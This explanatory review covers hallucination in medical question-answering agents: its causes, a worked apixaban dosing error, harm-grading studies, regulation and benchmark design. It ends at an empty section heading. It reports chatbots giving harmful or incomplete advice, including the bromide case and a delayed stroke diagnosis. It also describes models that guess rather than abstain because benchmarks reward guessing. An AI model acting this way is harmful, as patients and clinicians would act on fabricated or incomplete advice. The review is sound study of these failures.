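# Trustworthy medical agents: retrieval, hallucination detection and citation support in clinical question answering

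## What is a medical question-answering agent, and what counts as a hallucination?

A medical question-answering agent is software that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to look up medical evidence and answer questions from clinicians or patients, usually with citations. Its answers read well whether or not they are right. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false, or if the evidence it should rest on does not support it. The word covers several quite different mistakes, and studies disagree about which ones to count.

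### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely one. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of training. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of text, with an objective that rewards matching the text but has no separate term for truth. Further training on instructions paired with good responses makes the model answer instructions rather than merely continue the text. Reinforcement learning then steers it towards answers that people prefer.

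Bad training text adds errors, but cleaning it up would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining creates pressure towards hallucination even when the text contains no errors at all. They start from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort them with the model's own probabilities: anything above a fixed threshold counts as valid. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, because

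error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. The model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate for facts without a pattern is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong.

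The usual dose of a common drug appears in many of the documents a model is trained on, but one patient's blood result from last Tuesday is in none of them. Without access to the patient's record, any value the model gives for that result is a guess.

Later training removes many of these errors, though not all. Kalai and colleagues partly blame scoring. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so wrong guesses are not penalised. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), extends the analysis to models that search and retrieve.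 An agent whose search turns up nothing useful must still either guess or decline.

### What turns a model into an agent

The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* distinguishes agents from chatbots and tool-using models. A chatbot answers one turn at a time, and a tool-using model can call a calculator or a database before answering. An agent keeps a goal over several rounds of acting and observing the result, and revises its plan as it goes.

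Developers write this loop into the instructions for these systems. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026), which concerns agents in general rather than medical ones, the agent has a search tool that returns the five sentences most relevant to the query from each matching passage, and a read tool that opens a passage in full. The agent searches, reads, evaluates what it has, searches again if necessary, and answers. *FaithMed* (2026) uses a stricter format in which each turn must contain exactly one action, either a search or a final answer, and the agent should answer only after verifying the key medical facts. The agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of clinical evidence synthesis, may also stop by concluding that the evidence is insufficient.

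The difference between a snippet and a full passage matters in medicine because a snippet can include one criterion from a dosing rule but omit the sentence that explains how the criteria combine. An agent that answers from the snippet can then get the rule wrong even though its source is genuine. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that more steps also create more places for a mistake to start and spread. Evaluators therefore need to check the agent's sequence of actions as well as its final text.

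Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, define an agent more formally as six modules (perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection) working under partial observability. This means the system can't observe the patient's condition directly and must estimate it from images, earlier reports and tool outputs. Their survey mostly covers medical imaging, but the definition fits text agents well enough, since a search returns some documents without indicating which ones it missed.

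### Three kinds of question

Some questions are about general medical knowledge, such as which drug doctors usually try first for type 2 diabetes. Medical exams include many of these questions, and a good textbook answers most of them.

Guideline and literature questions are about what the published evidence currently supports. The right answer depends on particular documents and may change when a new trial appears. *DeepER-Med* (2026) describes an agent for such questions. It splits a research question into smaller ones, first about the core concepts and then about the links between them. It assigns each to the specialised agent that suits it, then combines the results.

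Record questions are about one patient, such as whether their blood count fell in March, and general medical knowledge alone cannot answer them. The system in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) answers questions about people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, whose notes are spread over time and across document types. It plans its lookups and sets explicit conditions for stopping. It then fetches reports and laboratory values by type and date, runs fixed clinical scoring calculators, searches again when the evidence is insufficient, and cites its sources inline.

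Many real questions mix these. A dosing question often needs a rule from a published document and three or four numbers from the chart, and the agent can get either the rule or the numbers wrong.

### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

Earlier research on tasks such as summarisation distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be verified from it. This worked when every task came with a source, but chatbot users ask open questions without one. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed sorting errors by whether the statement should be checked against established facts or against the material and instructions that the user supplied.

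A factuality error contradicts established medical knowledge or has no basis in it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) gives clinical examples of both. "Metformin is first-line therapy in type 1 diabetes" is a contradiction, because any reference work refutes it. A made-up figure, such as a sign that appears in "roughly 12%" of cases, is a fabrication if no reference can support or refute it.

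A faithfulness error conflicts with, or goes beyond, the source or patient record that the system was given. For example, the agent might mention a history of heart failure that appears nowhere in the discharge note. Self-contradiction counts too, as in Jang and colleagues' example of an answer that describes renal function as normal but advises adjusting for renal impairment. Huang and colleagues also include answers that ignore the user's instruction, for instance by answering a question that the user wanted translated.

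Checking only the final answer misses some hallucinations, because a system can reach the right conclusion for reasons the source does not support. Jang and colleagues note that clinicians act on the reasons as well as the conclusion.

### A worked example: the apixaban dose

Apixaban, sold as Eliquis, is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take it to lower their risk of stroke. Consider a 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well.) A clinician asks an agent for the right dose, and it replies:

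> Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age. This patient's creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL, and the label lists a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more among its criteria for a lower dose. The patient therefore qualifies for the reduced dose and should take 2.5 mg twice daily. [Source: Eliquis label]

The source is a genuine label published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, lists the usual dose for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation as 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of the following: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. A copy of the label that the drug repackager RemedyRepack (2025) filed in August 2025 still lists the April changes as the latest major ones.

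This patient meets one of the three criteria, so the dose should be 5 mg, assuming the atrial fibrillation is nonvalvular and the patient takes no interacting drug. Under a separate instruction on the label, people who also take ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir should take half the 5 mg dose.

Splitting the answer into claims, single statements that someone can check one at a time, shows where it fails.

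| Claim | True? | Does the label support it? | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age | Yes | No | No |
| 2. The patient's creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more is one of the label's criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. The patient qualifies for the reduced dose | No | No, its rule gives the opposite result | No |
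| 5. The patient should take 2.5 mg twice daily | No | No, its rule gives 5 mg | No |

Claim 1 is true but unsupported. Any cardiology textbook would confirm it, but the agent did not cite one, and a reader who checked the label would not find it there. Claims 2 and 3 are true and supported, but by different documents, so the label should be cited for claim 3 but not claim 2. Claims 4 and 5 are neither true nor supported. They are both factuality and faithfulness errors because the label is both the supplied source and the accepted authority on the dose.

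A claim can also be false even when the cited document supports it. Suppose the agent had cited a clinic handout that mistakenly gave raised creatinine alone as grounds for the lower dose. Claim 5 would match the handout, but the patient would still get the wrong dose. Checking a claim against the cited document therefore cannot replace checking it against the facts of medicine and of the patient, or vice versa.

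An agent can recommend the right dose for the wrong reason. One that advised 5 mg "because a creatinine of 1.6 is below the label's cut-off" would pass any test that scored only the dose.

### Omissions, outdated advice and honest uncertainty

If the agent's reply contained only claims 2 and 3, both would be true and supported, but a hurried reader would still conclude that the patient needs the lower dose, because the reply leaves out the requirement for two criteria. A method that checks only the stated claims will not find this omission. Studies differ in how they treat omissions. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, list failure to identify contraindications among the high-risk forms of hallucination. Graders in *EvidenceAgentBench* instead mark each answer against a list of required points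 and give no credit for partial or implied coverage. Keeping omissions separate from hallucinations seems better, since finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should have contained.

An agent that accurately repeats a withdrawn guideline makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, because its answer matches the source but is wrong about current medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) treat outdated references as a separate category of hallucination in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Patient facts can also become outdated. When the patient in the example turns 80, a second criterion will apply. If the creatinine is still 1.5 or above, 2.5 mg will then be the correct dose, and the agent's mistaken sentence will be true.

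Honest uncertainty is not a hallucination. If the record did not include the patient's weight, the agent should reply that the dose depends on it, because the patient meets two criteria at 60 kg or less and only one above that. Declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient is called abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 preprint, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. How readily a system should abstain depends on how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, guessing improves the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. An agent that abstained when the record included the weight would be unhelpful, but it would not be hallucinating.

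### Why published rates do not line up

There is no agreed definition of hallucination in healthcare. The 2026 report *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes existing definitions as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content, including flawed reasoning. Narrower definitions are also common. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, the hallucination rate is the share of references that are fake or inaccurate. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, it is the share of cases with at least one recommendation or reason that conflicts with guidelines or with the case data.

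The hallucination rate of the apixaban answer depends on what is counted. Two of its five claims are false, which gives a rate of 40%. If we count every claim that neither the label nor the record supports, claim 1 is included too, and the rate is 60%. The complex-case study's method would count the whole answer as a hallucinated case, which gives 100%. The answer's only reference is genuine and relevant, so counting bad references gives 0%.

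The same effect appears in a real study, *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*. When the model worked from human transcripts, hallucinated text made up 2.35% of the average output, but 28 of the 327 outputs (8.56%) contained at least one hallucination. A study's reported rate also may not match its definition, even when the definition is careful. Jang and colleagues define inconsistency with the source to include claims that the source doesn't mention, but their published rate counts only claims that the source contradicts.

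Heydari and Alavi found 21 sources that met their criteria, of which only five were empirical studies. They did not pool the results, partly because the definitions of hallucination differed so much.

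## Why is hallucination in clinical care treated as a safety problem?

A hallucination injures a patient only if someone acts on it. Published hallucination rates count sentences, references or cases, so they don't measure how often someone acts on a hallucination or how severely the patient is harmed as a result.

### From a false sentence to an injured patient

The error in the apixaban answer is easy to miss at a glance because the creatinine value is correct and the label is genuine. A clinician who remembers the two-criteria rule or opens the label will catch it. One who does neither may prescribe half the right dose, which could leave the patient less protected against stroke.

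People mostly ask an agent about things they don't know, so they are often poorly placed to judge the answer. The outcome may not expose the error either. If this patient has a stroke eight months later, it will look like a result of the disease, because strokes also happen to people on the correct dose. The clinician then has no reason to recheck the answer, and the developer never hears about the error. Most physicians in Kim and colleagues' survey had encountered AI hallucinations, as Heydari and Alavi note, but the physicians could report only the ones they had noticed.

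The chance that an answer leads to an injury is a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(injury) = P(error) × P(nobody catches it) × P(someone acts on it) × P(the action injures the patient)

A more accurate model makes fewer serious errors, but clinicians can miss a larger share of them because people check a reliable system less. This is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In an invented example, if 5% of a system's answers contain a serious error and clinicians catch 90% of those errors, 0.5% of answers still have an error that gets through. A better system, with serious errors in only 1% of answers, lets through just as many if clinicians catch only half. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) warns that increasingly capable systems can raise the risk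 to patients in this way.

### Two documented cases

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and began to see and hear things that were not there. The cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

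His doctors never saw the conversation, so what ChatGPT told him is uncertain. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a true statement and applied it to his food. If so, the injury came from a missing warning rather than a hallucination in the strict sense.

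*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct error. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain, and can be a warning sign of a stroke. The patient relied on ChatGPT's mistaken assessment of the symptoms, which delayed treatment in a potentially life-threatening situation.

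Both cases involve general chatbots that newer models have since replaced. They show that such injuries happen but not how often, because a case becomes known only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a doctor writes it up.

### Why severity matters as well as frequency

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by their potential effect on the patient. They used GPT-4, now an old model, to write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, looking for unsupported sentences and missing clinically relevant information. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled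 disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%).

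Counting omissions as well as hallucinations affects which system a hospital should choose. Across 25 notes, one of the free-text prompts produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while a prompt that required structured output produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The structured prompt looks safer, even though it produced one more major hallucination.

The researchers also rated major errors on a five-level scale that combines the injury with the number of patients affected. One death counts as "major" on this scale and several deaths as "catastrophic". The number of patients is especially relevant to question-answering agents because an agent that misreads a dosing rule may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, while a false sentence in one patient's note mostly endangers that patient.

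Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the major/minor grading at a hospital in Kyoto. Nine of the 11 AI-drafted summaries they examined contained at least one error, and 10 of the 19 hallucinations were major. The sample is tiny, and Nakano and Imura did the rating themselves. Therapists at the hospital check and correct every draft, and the median time per summary, including this checking, fell from 23 minutes to 10. That gives staff a good reason to keep using the tool, so patients depend on how carefully the therapists read the drafts.

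Few researchers grade errors in this way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### NOHARM: harmful advice and missing advice

Wu and colleagues graded advice rather than notes, using their benchmark NOHARM. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a real patient. The researchers changed details to protect patients' identities. Each case has ten variants with added or altered details that should not affect the advice.

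Eight language models proposed actions for each case, some sensible and some harmful, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 options, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A panel of 29 physicians rated them, with three physicians scoring each option from 1 to 9:

| Score | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out (harm of omission) |
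| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it (harm of commission) |

Scores of 1 and 9 mark severe potential harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 3 and 7 mild. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed. A language model matches each system's free-text answer to the list. Its matches agreed with physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

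In the July 2026 version of the study, answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which introduces an automated method of grading harm, reports that the systems were 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. The December 2025 version has figures for individual models, most of which are now dated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the clinical search tool LiSA 1.0 made between 11.8 and 14.6 severe errors per 100 cases. The weakest models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40. A case can contain several errors, so these figures are not percentages of cases.

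In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with preventive drugs, a slower infusion and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's response as the weaker one. It is an example of a plausible error, because the list of precautions makes the plan look careful.

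More than 80% of the severe errors in the July 2026 version, however, were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Omissions also occur in answers to drug questions. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which Heydari and Alavi summarise, tested eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems, and 75% of them overlooked contraindications, the reasons a patient should not take a drug.

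The share of omissions probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the automated grader often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. The mix of actions on the list also affects the share. In the December 2025 version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but also 63.9% for a control that picked actions at random. Wu and colleagues caution that their figures are not rates of real injuries. The figures describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as a complete plan and added no judgement of their own.

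NOHARM's questions come from doctors, who can apply some judgement to the answers. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patients' questions unsafe.

### How regulators and safety bodies frame the risk

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. The fourth condition, as quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the professional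 can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so need not rely primarily on them.

This gives citations legal weight, even though the condition does not mention them. An agent that answers from documents can most easily show its basis by linking each recommendation to the passage it is based on. The apixaban answer is wrong, but a clinician could discover the error by reading the cited label. If the reference were invented or irrelevant, the clinician would have no basis to review.

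A link alone probably isn't enough, because FDA also recommends, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, patient population, required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Developers have long struggled to meet this condition, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosures recommended in the previous guidance (2022) as virtually impossible to provide.

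National Law Review reports that FDA's new guidance also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A citation may be useless in an emergency if the clinician has no time to check it. However, the law firm Hooper Lundy notes that FDA will not enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The apixaban question plausibly fits this exception, since the label gives one dose for each patient.

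The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients can't qualify for it. General chatbots mostly fall outside device rules anyway, because their makers do not market them for medical use. The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of these chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards, and its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that they are not regulated as medical devices.

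ECRI's ranking criteria include severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness, public profile and preventability, according to the trade publication Home Health Line (2026), so the ranking is not a count of injuries. Insidiousness means how easily a hazard escapes notice, and it fits fluent errors well. The ranking also does not assess specialised medical agents. According to Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026), ECRI tested common chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and deliberately left out health applications such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

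Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, classifies software by the severity of the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule could put an agent that advises on anticoagulant doses in class III, since a wrong dose can lead to a fatal stroke or bleed. The rule has no exception for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation.

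### Withdrawing the human check in Utah

These rules matter more when nobody reviews the output before it reaches the patient. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions only afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

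Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, but it is too short to detect rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistake in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 prescriptions with no serious mistake found, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures are valid only if the reviewing physicians miss nothing.

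Utah instead limits the severity of errors by allowing the system to choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than the wrong anticoagulant dose. The state had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but in those cases a clinician had made the original decision to prescribe.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy for medical imaging agents. An assisted agent needs a clinician to confirm every decision. A cooperative agent plans and carries out several steps, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs the whole workflow and involves a human only for exceptions. They found no imaging system that fully reaches full autonomy. The Utah pilot comes close to it for one narrow task after the 500th patient.

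### Compared with what?

Withholding an answer can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues included a "Do Nothing" control that recommended no action, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they tested. They argue that harm from AI advice should be compared with harm from the alternatives, since many patients have limited access to specialists.

"Do Nothing" is a weak baseline, however, because the primary care doctors in these cases were already worried enough to ask for help. A fairer comparison is with what those doctors would have done without AI. In the December 2025 version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases using ordinary reference sources. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points higher than theirs, while the weakest models' scores were 19.2 points lower.

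The July 2026 version adds a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI assistance significantly improved the plans, although many physicians made little use of it. Physicians often left out the AI's appropriate recommendations. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's own advice. The scoring may favour the sort of plan a language model writes, because language models proposed the actions on the scoring list.

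Human-written notes contain mistakes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions per note. Notes generated with their own free-text prompt had about 3.4 omissions each, which is close to the human rate.

The same reasoning applies to abstention. An agent that declined every NOHARM case would score about as badly as "Do Nothing", because the benchmark counts each missing action as an omission. In practice, a refusal that sends the doctor to a specialist is much safer than false reassurance, if the specialist answers in time. For the apixaban question, the doctor could instead check the label in a minute or two, so the agent must be very accurate to be worth using. When a patient has a rare drug reaction and faces a three-month wait to see a specialist, a less reliable agent could still leave the patient better off.

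## How is an agent's hallucination rate measured?

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and both its numerator and denominator depend on the study's design. Researchers choose the questions, what to check the answers against, whether to count claims, answers or cases, and whether a person or a program does the grading. Any of these choices can change the rate as much as switching to a better model.

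### Claims, answers and documents

Suppose 3% of an agent's claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer has no false claim is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The other 46% of answers contain at least one. With a share p of false claims and n claims per answer,

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Errors tend to cluster within answers. In the apixaban answer, the wrong dose followed from the false statement that the patient qualified for it. When errors cluster, the same number of false claims affects fewer answers. A thousand 20-claim answers contain 20,000 claims, of which 600 are false at a 3% rate. If every answer with an error contained exactly three false claims, 200 answers would be affected, or 20%, rather than the 46% expected if errors were independent.

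The same arithmetic explains some of the spread in published figures. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, a rate almost 30 times as high. But Asgari's notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain a hallucination. Most of the gap comes from counting sentences in one study and whole summaries in the other.

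A rate per claim also falls when an answer is padded with correct statements. Adding 15 true sentences about atrial fibrillation to the apixaban answer would lower the agent's rate from 40% to 10%, but the patient would still get the wrong dose. Counting errors per document avoids this problem. *CuraView* (2026) recommends that measure, citing a comparison in which documents written by language models averaged 2.91 distinct errors and physicians' versions averaged 1.82. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per generated text for ChatEHR, a Stanford system that gives a language model a patient's whole record. An average of 0.73 could mean one error in most texts or many errors in a few, so reports should also give the share of documents with at least one error.

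### What the grader compares the answer with

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no confirmed hallucinations in 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The prompts supplied the clinical facts that each letter needed, which left little room to invent anything. Only five letters received a detailed manual review, and finding no hallucinations in those five is, on its own, compatible with a true rate as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

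The measured rate depends just as much on what answers are checked against. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict graders count ordinary clinical inference as hallucination. If a record gives a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL and an answer adds that the kidneys may be working less well than normal, a strict grader marks the addition as unsupported, though most doctors would accept it. But a grader that allows inferences may also accept wrong ones, such as "the patient qualifies for the reduced dose."

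Whether a statement is true can depend on local conditions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) from a system for African primary care. In one of these responses, the system flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A grader using a textbook written for sea level might have missed this error.

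Automated graders also make mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated verifier flagged 606 instances in answers about European heart guidelines. Experts confirmed 284 of them (47%) as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors. The other 87 were differences between sources or guideline versions. Reporting the raw flags would have more than doubled the hallucination count. When the flags were grouped into 160 audit rows, 59 rows (37%) were true hallucinations.

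About two-thirds of those 59 involved a wrong numeric threshold, or the wrong strength or logic of a recommendation. Fabricated attributions made up only 10%. A grader who looks mainly for invented drugs and references would therefore miss most of the errors, including ones like the one about apixaban.

### Exam questions with traps

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) uses medical exam questions from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States to test models for hallucination. In one test, "none of the above" replaces the correct option. For the apixaban case, the options would be 2.5 mg, 7.5 mg, 10 mg and "none of the above". In another test, the model evaluates a randomly chosen answer, and a third uses fake or nonsensical questions. Four more tests check the model's memory of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for instance by having it give the link for a title.

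A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25, which is a mild penalty. If a blank answer scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score whenever the guess was more than 20% likely to be right, so even a random guess among four options would gain points on average. The published scores also don't fit this formula. One exceeds 188, but an average of +1s and −0.25s cannot exceed 1, or 100 as a percentage.

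In the 2023 results, which are now dated, Llama-2 70B judged proposed answers best, with 42% accuracy, and Falcon 40B spotted 99.89% of the fake questions. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that called every question fake would score 100% on a test containing only fake questions.

Newer models still hallucinate when a task contains traps. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on complex clinical tasks with traps such as fabricated medical data and nonexistent guidelines. The best model, Claude-4-Sonnet, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and some open-source models exceeded 57%.

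These rates come from questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and ordinary questions contain fewer features that do so. Multiple-choice scoring also does not check the model's explanation. The PubMed tests provide little information about an agent that can search, because it can look up the link.

### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. For the apixaban question, an answer might earn points for recommending 5 mg twice daily, explaining that the patient meets only one of the criteria for a lower dose, and checking for interacting drugs. *HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. According to The Decoder, it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with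 one another.

Scores depend heavily on which conversations and criteria count. OpenAI published results in 2025 for the full benchmark, a harder subset, and a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated:

| Model | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

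GPT-4o scores either nothing or almost 90%, without any change to the model.

The successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consulting on a patient's care, writing documents and researching the literature. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. In May, OpenAI released a faster model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that this model performs close to the company's frontier models on a set of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional.

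Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 59 therefore does not mean that 41% of ordinary answers are bad. OpenAI also built the benchmark and ran its own models on it, which could favour them, although it chose examples that its own models found difficult, which works against them.

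A rubric score is also not a hallucination rate, because it combines accuracy with completeness, communication and other qualities, and the grader looks for what the physicians anticipated. An answer that meets every criterion for the apixaban case but adds a made-up trial loses no points unless a criterion covers invented evidence. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, which is one reason to adjust for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) does in its HealthBench Professional results.

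### Questions about one patient's record

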